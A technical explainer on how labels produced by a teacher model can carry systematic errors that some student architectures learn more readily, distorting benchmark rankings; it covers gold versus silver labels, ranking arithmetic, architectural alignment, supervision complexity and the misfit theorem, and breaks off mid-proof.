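# Shortcut learning when machine-made labels favour one model architecture

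## How labels made by a model can favour one architecture

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as a photograph tagged "dog" or a video frame with a mark on the spot where a person is looking. People used to supply most of these labels, but now another model often does, because it is faster and cheaper. That model's mistakes follow patterns, and a model trained on its labels can learn those patterns along with the task. Some network designs learn a given pattern more readily than others. If the test labels come from the same source, a design that is good at reproducing the mistakes can score higher than one that is more often right.

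### The basic terms

A **teacher** is a model whose outputs serve as labels for training or testing, and a **student** is a model that learns from a teacher's labels. For example, in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, Lewis and Fu (2026) used a large model called Gaze-LLE to label 361,045 training examples with the point each person was looking at. Their smallest student ran 32 times faster than the teacher on a laptop processor.

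A **hard label** is only the teacher's answer, such as "dog". A **soft label** is the set of probabilities behind that answer, such as 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% fox, or the raw scores (logits) used to compute them. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student that simply matches the teacher's predictions also learns its systematic errors.

**Gold labels** come from qualified people who work independently of the models under test, such as two radiologists who read a scan without seeing any software's output. **Silver labels** come from a model, or from people who edit a model's output. If the same radiologists correct a report that software drafted, the result is silver, because any software error they overlook stays in the label.

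**Architecture** means the structural design of a network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A transformer relates every part of its input to every other part, and a graph network passes information along links between items, such as citations between papers. A **model family** is a group of models that share a developer's design, training data or starting weights. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 are both transformers, but they belong to different families. The distinction matters because a student may agree with its teacher because of shared training data rather than architecture.

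**Inductive bias** is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions to others that fit the training data equally well. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does, a learner can fit the labels by detecting either cows or grass. Its inductive bias determines which it uses.

### Shortcuts when the labels are right

The grass rule is a **shortcut**. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which work on the training data but fail on fresh data of the same kind. A shortcut also works on fresh data of this kind and fails only when the data change, for instance when the cow is on a beach. The intended solution still works after that change.

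Their toy experiment shows how this happens. They trained a small fully connected network, in which each unit has its own connection to every unit in the previous layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use their positions and ignore their appearance.

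According to a footnote to the experiment, a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. The network applies the same filters across the whole picture, which makes position hard to use. The same data can therefore offer a shortcut to one architecture and not to another.

Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to four things: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) and the optimisation method. To attribute a result to the architecture, researchers have to hold the other three fixed.

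### What changes when the label is wrong

Labels made by a teacher model can contain systematic errors. In the usual account of shortcuts, by contrast, the label is correct and the model relies on a spurious cue, such as the grass in a picture of a cow.

Suppose we use the fully connected network from the star-and-moon experiment as a teacher to label new pictures in which the shapes can appear anywhere, and it labels every moon at the top right as a star. A student that classifies by position will match all of these labels. Where the teacher is wrong, a student that classifies by shape will give the correct answer, but a test based on the teacher's labels will count that answer as an error.

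Shortcuts are a worse problem when the labels are wrong in a systematic way, because the intended solution then scores lower than the shortcut on the ordinary test. With correct labels, the two score the same, so the test can't distinguish them. Testing on different data, the standard way to expose a shortcut, also stops working if the same teacher labels that data.

Such a pattern is a **label artefact**, a regularity in the labels that depends on the input and comes from the labelling process, not the task. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write the artefact as a function g(x) of the input x, and the correct labels as f(x). A student trained on the teacher's labels learns from a mixture of f and g, and how easily it picks up g depends partly on how well its architecture suits g.

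### Which errors distort a comparison

Most wrong labels do not reverse a ranking of student models, but they can when some students are able to predict them better than others.

Completely random errors are harmless, at least in a test set. If a coin flip decides which star-and-moon labels are wrong, the errors don't depend on the picture, so no student can learn to match them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. Suppose the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and the right label is still the most common one within each class. Then, if some available classifier is always right, it also gets the highest expected score on the noisy labels, equal to the share of labels that are correct. The theorem covers only the top of the ranking, but when the errors also spread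 evenly over the other classes, the whole ranking stays the same, because the expected score on the noisy labels then rises linearly with true accuracy.

Random errors in the *training* labels can still reduce accuracy. A powerful network trained on too few examples memorises the errors, and some architectures may memorise more of them than others. This loss of accuracy is real, though, so it should appear in the test results.

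A bias that every architecture learns equally well is more serious for users, but it does not distort the comparison between architectures. Suppose the teacher labels every small star a moon because moons in its training pictures were smaller. Both kinds of network can measure size, so both students copy the mistake and neither gains an advantage.

The remaining kind of error, a bias that some architectures learn more easily than others, is the only kind that raises one architecture in the ranking and lowers another. For example, the teacher's labels depend on position, and the fully connected student learns this bias but the convolutional student does not.

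Real teachers do not make errors at random. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, had GPT-4o-mini label ten collections of linked items and compared its errors with artificial ones at the same rate. In repeated runs on one collection of scientific papers, random errors were spread across the papers, while GPT-4o-mini repeatedly mislabelled the same ones. Its errors were often plausible. For example, it filed a book called *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" when the right category was "World".

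Errors that follow a pattern also reduced accuracy more than random ones. In the collection of history books, about 32% of the labels were wrong. A graph network called GraphSAGE reached 83.2% accuracy with clean labels, 82.4% with evenly spread random errors and 66.5% with the language model's errors. This is good evidence that students can learn a teacher's mistakes. Establishing whether those mistakes favour particular architectures would require comparing how different students respond to the same mistakes.

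### Four combinations of training and test labels

The test labels determine whether a copied mistake helps or hurts a student's score. Training and test labels can each be gold or silver.

| Training labels | Test labels | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | The student has no teacher errors to copy, and the score estimates true accuracy. |
| Gold | Silver | The student loses credit when it is right and the teacher is wrong. It gains credit when it happens to make the same mistake. |
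| Silver | Gold | Each copied error lowers the score. |
| Silver | Silver | Each copied error raises the score. |

A fair test of a model trained on silver labels uses gold labels, and the results can be disappointing. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to find names in text using labels from large language models, then tested them on gold labels. On the OntoNotes dataset, the language model scored 66.2 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. The student trained on its labels scored 65.5, while a student trained on clean labels scored 82.0. Across all four datasets, the language model's student stayed within about 3 points of its teacher, and the clean-label student scored between 9 and 17 points higher than the language model's student.

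When the training and test labels are both machine-made, copying the teacher's errors improves a student's score instead of lowering it. One of Lewis and Fu's students had an average error of 0.172 (in units of image size) against its own teacher's labels, while a student trained on human annotation had an error of 0.210 against human annotation. When the first student was also tested against the human annotation, its error rose to 0.325.

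An advantage for one architecture is easy to overlook when students are trained on gold labels and tested on silver labels made by a teacher model. The students never see the teacher's mistakes, so they can't copy them directly. But a student whose inductive bias is similar to the teacher's may make the same mistakes, which are then scored as correct.

Developers use validation sets to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, so the validation labels influence the final model. Merdjanovska and colleagues assume that no clean data are available before the final test, so they choose their models using noisy validation labels. Lewis and Fu also decide when to stop training by measuring agreement with the kind of labels the student was trained on. In a design like this, copying label errors can help a student during selection but lower its final score.

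### The arithmetic of a reversed ranking

For tasks with one right answer per item, a short identity shows how much copied errors are worth. Four quantities go into it:

- p is the teacher's accuracy, meaning the share of test labels that are right.
- a is the student's accuracy on the correctly labelled items.
- e is the **error-copy rate**, the share of the teacher's wrong labels that the student reproduces.
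- r is the **recovery rate**, the share of the teacher's wrong labels on which the student gives the right answer.

The student's **label score** is its agreement with the silver labels, and its **true score** is its agreement with the right answers:

label score = pa + (1 − p)e

true score = pa + (1 − p)r

The first term is the same in both lines, so the two scores can differ only because of the items that the teacher got wrong. On those items, the student can copy the error, correct it, or give a different wrong answer, so e and r add up to at most 1. If there are only two possible answers, they add up to exactly 1.

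Now take a test set of 1,000 items on which the teacher mislabelled 100, so that p is 0.9, and compare two students.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 correctly labelled items | 860 | 880 |
| Teacher's errors copied, of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Teacher's errors corrected, of 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Other wrong answers on those 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Label score** | **94%** | **90%** |
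| **True score** | **87%** | **95%** |

Student A scores four points higher than the other student on the silver labels but eight points lower on the true labels. It does worse on the items the teacher labelled correctly and much worse on those the teacher labelled incorrectly. It leads on the silver labels only because it repeats 60 more of the teacher's mistakes than the other student does.

If the 100 errors had been random, the label scores would have been too low but would still have ranked the students correctly. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, a student with a true score of 95% would score about 85.6% against the labels on average, and one with a true score of 87% would score about 78.4%.

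Two rules follow from the identity. The first is that a student can't have a label score above p without copying the teacher, since a student that copied nothing could reach p at most. Student A's score of 94%, with a teacher that is right 90% of the time, is therefore enough to show that it copied, without checking individual items. Student B shows that label scores can also understate accuracy. A student that was never wrong would score only 90% here, while a perfect replica of the teacher would score 100%.

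The second rule concerns the gap between two students. Subtracting one line of the identity from the other shows that a student's label score differs from its true score by (1 − p)(e − r), which puts it at most 1 − p above or below. A student that leads by more than 2(1 − p) in label score must therefore also have the higher true score. With a teacher that is 90% accurate, the lead has to exceed 20 points, which few published comparisons show. Confirming a smaller lead requires measuring e and r with gold labels.

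*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports both rates for 34 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. People made ImageNet's labels, so this tests the arithmetic, not a machine teacher. On 1,428 images with a wrong label and an agreed correction, the large network NASNet-large reproduced the wrong label on 19.6% and gave the corrected label on 66.3%. The much smaller ResNet-18 reproduced the wrong label on 6.5% and gave the corrected label on 82.4%. On those images alone, NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th when the corrected labels replaced the original ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

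The ranking hardly changed on the full test set because these errors made up only about 2.9% of the images that the corrected test kept. The identity implies that correcting them shrinks NASNet-large's lead over ResNet-18 by less than one percentage point. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of such errors rose to about 9%.

For these measurements, a ResNet-50 picked out the suspect labels and proposed corrections, which human raters then accepted or rejected. This may favour networks similar to that ResNet-50, and the two models with the highest recovery rates are a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. But architecture alone cannot explain the ranking, because a second ResNet-50, from a different software library, came 28th.

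The value of p is also less certain than the example suggests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two human relabellings of the ImageNet validation set. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to one and 15.7% according to the other, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. A high error rate also does not always distort the ranking. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model failed to classify, and Guo finds that 32% of the images in the part drawn from ImageNet have no correct label. Rescoring models on that part with the relabelled classes changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. Although 1 − p was large, the best model matched the wrong label about as often as it gave a correct one.

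## Predicting which architecture will find a teacher's errors easy to learn

Errors that a student copies from its teacher change a ranking only when the other students copy fewer of them, so it would help to know before training which architecture is most likely to copy them. In 2020 Li and colleagues proposed predicting this by comparing how many examples an architecture needs to learn the correct labels with how many it needs to learn the errors. A method from 2023 replaces the counting with a calculation on the student's gradients. Experiments up to 2026 support both methods in simple settings, but mostly with errors that researchers planted by hand.

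### Architectural alignment

**Architectural alignment** means how few examples an architecture needs to learn a given function. It has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values. Li and colleagues adapt the definition from earlier work by Xu and colleagues:

1. Split the function f into parts that apply one after another, f₁ to fₙ.
2. Match each part to a module of the network, such as a layer or a block of layers.
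3. For each pair, find the number of examples the module needs to learn its part to within an error ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ.
4. Take the largest of these numbers.

If M stands for the number of examples and Nⱼ for the module that handles part fⱼ, the definition is

alignment(N, f) = maxⱼ M(fⱼ, Nⱼ, ε, δ)

A smaller number means better alignment. The definition takes the largest count because a single module that has not learned its part spoils the output. If no one knows how to split the function, n is 1 and the measure is the number of examples the whole network needs.

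The forecast comes from computing this number for both the correct labels f and the label artefact g. A network should mostly learn the task if it needs few examples for f and many for g, but should learn the artefact if it needs few for g. Nobody can write down the function "is this a dog?" as a chain of simple parts, so outside toy problems researchers have to estimate the number by training networks. Even if an architecture matches a function's structure, the network may not compute that function. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that what a network computes depends on its learned weights as well as its architecture.

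### Predictive power and the theorem

A network trained on bad labels may compute the right features internally and then map them to the wrong answers. To detect this, Li and colleagues measure **predictive power**. They take the trained network, record its internal features for a small set of inputs with clean labels, and fit a linear model that predicts the clean labels from those features. The linear model's error on fresh data is the predictive power, so a lower number is better. (For classification they report accuracy, where higher is better.)

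In one test, a graph network was trained to report the largest number of links at any node, with noise averaging +10 added to the training labels. The network's own answers had large errors because it had learned the shift. A linear model fitted to the network's features with 10% clean labels brought the error below 5%.

The choice of layer can affect such a measurement. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares four vision architectures and finds shortcuts spread throughout the network. Shallow layers mostly encode the spurious cue, while deep layers mostly lose the correct feature, but the pattern varies a lot between architectures and datasets. Li and colleagues read the features from a point near the output. Checking several depths is safer when comparing architectures.

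Their theorem covers a special case. Suppose that the correct and the wrong labels both depend on the same features h(x), so that

f(x) = f_r(h(x)) and g(x) = g_r(h(x)),

and that f_r is linear. Then a network that aligns well with f still learns features with good predictive power from the noisy labels. The reasoning is short. Both kinds of label require h, so even the wrong ones help the network to learn it, and a linear model with clean labels can then recover f_r.

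The assumptions are narrow. The proof requires the modules to be trained one at a time, each on the correct output for its own part, but such intermediate labels rarely exist in practice. It also requires more clean examples than the layer has features, and it shows only that *some* learning algorithm succeeds. The assumption of shared features fits a labeller that confuses deer with horses reasonably well, but it fits poorly when a teacher relies on position in a task about recognising shapes, and that kind of error can distort a comparison. The theorem also covers only half of the forecast, that a network suited to the task keeps useful features. Li and colleagues rely on experiments for the other half, that a network suited to the errors will learn them.

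### The graph experiment

Li and colleagues used random graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, with a number attached to each node. The nodes are like people, the numbers like their ages and the links like their friendships. The correct label was the largest number in the graph (the oldest person's age). In a random share of the training graphs, they replaced it with the largest number of links at any node (the most friends any person has).

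They trained three students, and the structure of each determines which of these labels it can compute easily:

- **DeepSet** ignores the links. It processes each person separately and takes the largest result. That is almost the correct rule already, and without links it cannot count friends.
- **Max-max** takes the largest value among each person's friends, then the largest of those across all people. This again gives the highest age. It is no use for counting, because the largest of five ones is one, and so is the largest of fifty.
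- **Max-sum** adds up values across each person's friends, then takes the largest total. If the network learns to output 1 for every friend, each total is a friend count and the largest total is exactly the wrong label. Ages are harder for it, since ten friends aged 20 add up to 200 and outrank a single friend aged 90.

When many labels were wrong, all three students had large test errors, including DeepSet, which cannot learn the wrong labels at all. Their internal features differed far more than their test errors did. A linear model fitted to the features with clean labels cut the error about tenfold for DeepSet and a thousandfold for max-max, but barely reduced it for max-sum.

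This fits the forecast, but max-sum was also a poor match for the correct labels. When Li and colleagues trained the students on clean data only, the linear model's error was about 3% for max-sum and 0.01% for max-max. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a student learning the wrong labels easily from the effect of it learning the right ones with difficulty. Untrained networks were also a useful baseline. The features of a DeepSet with random weights already predicted the target almost perfectly, so its good result came more from its design than from training.

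### CIFAR-Easy

A second experiment used two students that could both learn the task. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Li and colleagues made CIFAR-Easy by colouring one pixel pink near the top left corner of each photograph and using the pixel's position as the correct label. The wrong label was the class of the object in the photograph.

With enough clean examples, a plain fully connected network and a convolutional network both reached 100% accuracy, but the plain network needed far fewer. As with the stars and moons, position is easy for a fully connected design and awkward for a convolutional one, which is better suited to recognising objects. The forecast is that object labels will harm the convolutional network more. These are the accuracies on the correct labels after ordinary training:

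| Training labels that are wrong | Plain network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, showing the object | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50%, showing the object | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75%, showing the object | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90%, showing the object | 31.1% | 13.2% |
| 80%, random | 97.6% | 10.2% |

A network can evidently learn the feature its architecture finds easy even when most of its labels indicate another. With 75% of the labels wrong, naming the object instead of the pixel, the plain network still scored 60%, while the convolutional one scored 27%.

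In the last row, the convolutional network fell to the level of guessing with 80% random labels, while the plain network hardly suffered. No network can predict random labels on new pictures, so some of the convolutional network's trouble must come from learning position slowly rather than from learning objects instead. An error-copy rate, here the share of test pictures on which the network named the object, would have separated the two causes. Li and colleagues also started the convolutional network at ten times the plain network's learning rate, so the networks differed in more than architecture.

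At 25% wrong labels, which is closer to what a useful teacher produces, the gap was under two points.

Neither the graph experiment nor CIFAR-Easy used a trained teacher. Researchers wrote the rule that produced the wrong labels, and they scored the students only against correct labels. A silver test could have changed the outcome. Suppose 75% of the test labels had also named the object and the rest had followed the pixel's position, with ten equally common classes and pixel positions unrelated to the objects. A student that always named the object would have agreed with 77.5% of the labels, and a student that always followed the pixel would have agreed with 32.5%.

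### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, ran an experiment that is in effect the reverse of CIFAR-Easy. The correct label was the object in the image, but a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels also revealed the label, because its position differed for each class. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four image datasets. All were almost perfectly accurate when tested with the patch and much less accurate without it. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, the fully connected networks lost more, and the transformers lost the most.

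That is the order one would expect for the two architectures Li and colleagues compared, because a convolutional network has trouble with position whether it is the task or the shortcut. But the labels here were all correct, so the result is about how networks choose between two cues that agree, not whether they copy errors. Suhail and Sethi also found that higher learning rates increased reliance on the patch in every architecture. When architectures are compared at different learning rates, as on CIFAR-Easy, a difference between them could therefore come from the learning rate rather than the architecture.

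A model's resistance to random label errors is weak evidence that it will resist patterned ones. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tests a medical image classifier whose final stage is a variational quantum circuit, a small quantum computation with adjustable settings. When 30% or more of the labels were flipped at random, the classifier beat the comparison methods on all six datasets. The paper does not claim the same for errors concentrated on ambiguous images, where ambiguity was measured with a ResNet-18. Its explanation, which matches the alignment account, is that these errors partly follow the smooth structure of the classes, so the network's final stage can express some of them.

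*On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that learn from a trained teacher. A generator can memorise individual training pictures, and a student may inherit this defect. When the student had exactly the teacher's architecture, its memorisation rose steadily during training but stayed well below the teacher's. Students with a different configuration, or with starting weights far from the teacher's, memorised less. The matched student was also the only one whose image quality improved throughout training, so an architecture that makes a teacher's defects easier to learn may also make its skills easier to learn.

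### Supervision complexity

Counting examples requires training every candidate architecture many times. In *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) describe a measure that can be computed from just a network and a set of labels. They developed it to explain why students learn well from soft labels, not to study teachers' errors, but it applies to labels from any source.

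The prediction starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. For a neural network, the usual choice is the **neural tangent kernel** (NTK), which is the dot product of the two inputs' gradients. An input's gradient is a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the NTK as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny update of the weights. If the similarity is high, training on one input moves the output for the other by almost as much. Architecture matters because it helps determine which inputs have similar gradients.

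Put the similarities of n inputs into a matrix K and their labels, coded as +1 and −1, into a column Y. The **supervision complexity** of the labels is then

Y′K⁻¹Y

where Y′ is Y written as a row. If K has no inverse, the complexity counts as infinite.

When a network's weights change slightly, its outputs change roughly in proportion. Under this linear approximation, many different weight changes would fit the labels. If Y is the labels minus the network's current outputs, Y′K⁻¹Y is the squared length of the shortest such change. A low value means that the network can fit the labels with only a small change to its weights.

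Two inputs are enough for a worked example. Let each have a similarity of 1 with itself and s with the other, and let the network's current outputs be zero. Then

K⁻¹ = 1/(1 − s²) × [1, −s; −s, 1]

If the two labels are equal, the complexity is (2 − 2s)/(1 − s²), which simplifies to 2/(1 + s). If they are opposite, it is (2 + 2s)/(1 − s²), or 2/(1 − s). At s = 0.9, the complexity is 1.05 for equal labels and 20 for opposite labels. At s = 0, it is 2 in both cases.

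Now suppose the inputs are a star and a moon, both at the top right of the picture, and the teacher labels both as stars. Suppose also that the fully connected student treats them as similar because they share a position, while the convolutional student treats them as unrelated because their shapes differ.

| Student | Similarity s | Cost of the teacher's labels (both "star") | Cost of the correct labels |
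|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 1.05 | 20 |
| Convolutional | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The teacher's mistake is about half as hard to fit for the fully connected student as for the convolutional student, but the correct labels are ten times as hard.

The kernel also determines how fast the network learns each pattern. With a squared-error loss and small steps, the linearised network reduces its error on a pattern at a rate proportional to the matching eigenvalue of K, the factor by which K stretches that pattern. The eigenvalue is 1 + s for equal labels and 1 − s for opposite ones. At s = 0.9 these are 1.9 and 0.1, so the fully connected student learns the teacher's labels 19 times as fast as the correct ones and would reproduce the teacher's mistake if training stopped early.

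Harutyunyan and colleagues use supervision complexity in a bound on how often the student is wrong. For a two-class student that is a kernel method, with n training examples, the following holds with high probability:

student's error rate ≤ teacher's error rate + margin loss + 2(√(Y′K⁻¹Y) + 1) × √Tr(K) / (γn) + a small remainder

Tr(K) is the sum of the diagonal of K. The margin loss penalises training examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, or agrees by less than a chosen margin γ, so labels that are easier for the student give a better guarantee. But the teacher's error rate is a fixed term in the bound whether the student copies the errors or corrects them, so the bound does not distinguish between the two cases. The misfit, which measures how much of the labels a trained student leaves unfitted, is a separate quantity with its own theorem.

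### Calculating it for several candidate students

To compare architectures, the inputs and labels have to be the same for all of them. Adapted to the question of copied errors, the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues would run as follows:

1. Set aside inputs that no student trains on, with both gold labels and the teacher's labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 4,096 test examples, because the kernel on training examples comes to align with the training labels.
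2. Train each candidate briefly on the teacher's labels and save it at several points, including the start.
3. At each point, compute K from the gradients. Subtract the student's current outputs from the teacher's labels to get a remainder R, and do the same with the gold labels.
4. For each remainder, compute C = (1/n) × √(R′K⁻¹R × Tr(K)). The last factor removes differences of scale, since doubling every entry of K leaves C unchanged.
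5. For each student, divide C for the teacher's labels by C for the gold labels, and compare the ratios.

If a student's ratio is unusually low, the teacher's labels are easier for it to learn than the gold labels. The comparison with gold labels is essential because a low C for the teacher's labels alone might only mean that the architecture suits the task. The ratio is an addition to the published method, and Harutyunyan and colleagues did not test whether it predicts copied errors. For now, a low ratio is a reason to look more closely at a student, but it does not replace checking the student's errors.

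Measuring C only on the untrained network could miss the difference between candidates, because C can change during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues tracked C for a widened LeNet, a simple convolutional network, on a two-class image task. At the start of training, the dataset's labels and the teacher's predictions both looked as complex as random labels. Their complexity then fell, but rose again later as the network began to overfit.

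Raising the temperature, which flattens a teacher's probabilities, lowers the complexity of its soft labels partly by making the numbers smaller. Harutyunyan and colleagues also divided the complexity by the size of the labels, and after this adjustment the teacher's predictions were still simpler for the LeNet than the dataset's own labels were.

In a task with many classes, K has a row for every combination of input and class, so 4,096 inputs and ten classes give 40,960 rows and about 1.7 billion entries. Software can multiply K by a vector without storing the matrix, and many standard methods of solving the equations need only these products. The inverse of K is sensitive to near-duplicates. In the two-input example, opposite labels give a value of 20 at a similarity of 0.9 but 200 at 0.99, so a few almost identical inputs can dominate the result.

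### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue that help explain why students differ. **Predictivity** is how reliably the cue indicates the training labels. **Availability** is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input.

One study separately tested the effects of how well a feature predicts the class and how available it is to the network. It used artificial data in which each input combined a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, the researchers multiplied its contribution to the input. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, a network relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even though the shortcut was right only 85% of the time. This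 bias grew with the depth of the network, but networks with purely linear units showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues use several approximations to derive the trade-off mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's amplification and m the distance of its class averages from zero, which is larger for more predictive features. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × m. It can therefore be more sensitive to a less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. In a linear network, amplification creates no such bias.

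The effect also appears in photographs. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A ResNet-18 relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the type of bird. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, improved accuracy on water birds shown against land and land birds shown against water.

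When a teacher labels inputs by position, position becomes the more predictive cue for its labels, so a student may favour this shortcut even if it is not the more available cue. Position is more predictive for every student, because predictivity depends only on the inputs and the labels. Differences between architectures must therefore come from availability, which also depends on the student.

Availability was something Hermann and colleagues could set by hand in artificial data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, compute it for real images, using the same kernel as supervision complexity. For a column g of labels that follow a cue, they define

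availability = g′Kg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of K. In the star-and-moon example, the fully connected student gets 0.999 for the teacher's labels and 0.05 for the correct ones, and the convolutional student gets 0.71 for both. This formula does not invert K, so near-duplicates do less damage. The price is that it says little about small, hard-to-fit details in the labels, which the inverse picks up.

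Lim and colleagues applied it to a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using 500 random training images from each. On both datasets, the labels that followed the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels, and the network's predictions were closer to the shortcut labels. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, availability rose with the size of a patch that revealed the label.

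Of the recent tests, the one by Lim and colleagues is the closest to a working forecast, but it is partly circular. They found the shortcut labels by manually inspecting the trained network's predictions, then showed that these labels suited the same network. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present, and they did not compare how different architectures respond to the same teacher's errors. A forecast would have to compute availability for several architectures before measuring how often each one copies the teacher's errors.

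### Where the kernel approximation fails

All these kernel calculations treat K as constant during training, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In a real network, the kernel changes because the network learns new features from its data. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains the standard criticism of the theory, which is that the architecture alone determines a constant kernel's features.

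Training can also align the kernel with the labels. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds, across several architectures, that larger learning rates leave the final kernel more closely aligned with the training target. If that target is a teacher's labels, including their artefacts, a student's final kernel may be better aligned with the artefacts than its initial one was. Two candidates that look equally safe before training could therefore come to differ in how easily they learn the artefacts, partly because of the learning rate.

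*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses mathematically how features interact when the kernel is not constant. In its task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is informative alone. A simpler spurious feature also predicts the label, and during training it competes with the correct feature and eventually suppresses it. A calculation that gives each feature its own constant learning speed leaves out this competition.

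The approximation's errors are also uneven. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reports a performance gap between constant-kernel predictors and networks that learn features, with the constant kernel ahead only in a small range of sample sizes. But a kernel can give a poor estimate of a network's performance and still predict the order in which the network learns different functions. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected, feature-learning networks on images similar to CIFAR-10, and the networks learned a family of polynomial functions in the order the kernel theory predicted. This result is encouraging for a method that only has to rank labels by difficulty. However, the theory covers kernels that are unaffected by rotating the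 input, which fits fully connected networks but not convolutional ones, so it cannot be used to compare the two.

Many students now start from a pretrained language model, but fine-tuning such a model only sometimes stays close to the linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², on the distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ₀. They prove that a large enough λ limits how far the fine-tuned model can depart from its linearised version. Too strong a penalty reduces performance, so a developer can't simply raise λ until the theory applies.

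Even when the weights move far during training, developers can still compare how many examples each architecture needs to learn a cue. On CIFAR-Easy, Li and colleagues measured alignment by training both networks on increasing numbers of pictures with position labels and recording how many each needed to succeed. A developer who suspects that a teacher relies on position, length or some other simple cue can do the same with labels that follow only that cue. This requires many small training runs and a correct guess about the cue, but no assumptions about kernels.

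## Judging whether a student will copy its teacher's errors or correct them

An architecture that needs few examples to learn a teacher's errors is more likely to copy them, but this does not determine whether a particular student will. After training, developers can also measure the **misfit**, the student's remaining error against its teacher's labels. Under some conditions, the student has improved on its teacher by at least the misfit. But a student that is too weak for the task also has a large misfit, so a large misfit alone does not show improvement.

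### The misfit theorem

A large language model that learns from a smaller model's labels often ends up more accurate than the smaller model. To explain this, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. Their theorem compares the truth f, the teacher t and the student s. The error between any two of these functions is the average squared difference between their outputs. Out of all the functions it can represent, the student learns the one closest to the teacher. If those functions form a convex set, and the truth is one of them, then

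student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit

A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. The set of functions a student can learn is convex when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer, as they often do. The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher.

Suppose a model scores pictures using two independent cues, shape and position, each with an average of zero and an average square of one. Its two weights can be plotted as a point, and the error between two models is the squared distance between their points. The correct weights are (1, 0), because only shape matters. The teacher is at (1.3, 0.4), so it gives shape too much weight and also relies on position. Its true error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

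| Student | Where it lands | Misfit | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use shape only | (1.3, 0) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Can use shape and position | (1.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.25 |

The shape-only student copies the teacher's exaggeration but can't copy its reliance on position. On the teacher's silver labels, the shape-only student has an error of 0.16 and the other student has none, so this test ranks the better student lower.

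The proof takes five steps. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of a(x)b(x) over all inputs, and ‖a‖² for ⟨a, a⟩.

1. Move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, to s + λ(f − s). This function is still in the set, because the set is convex and contains both s and f.
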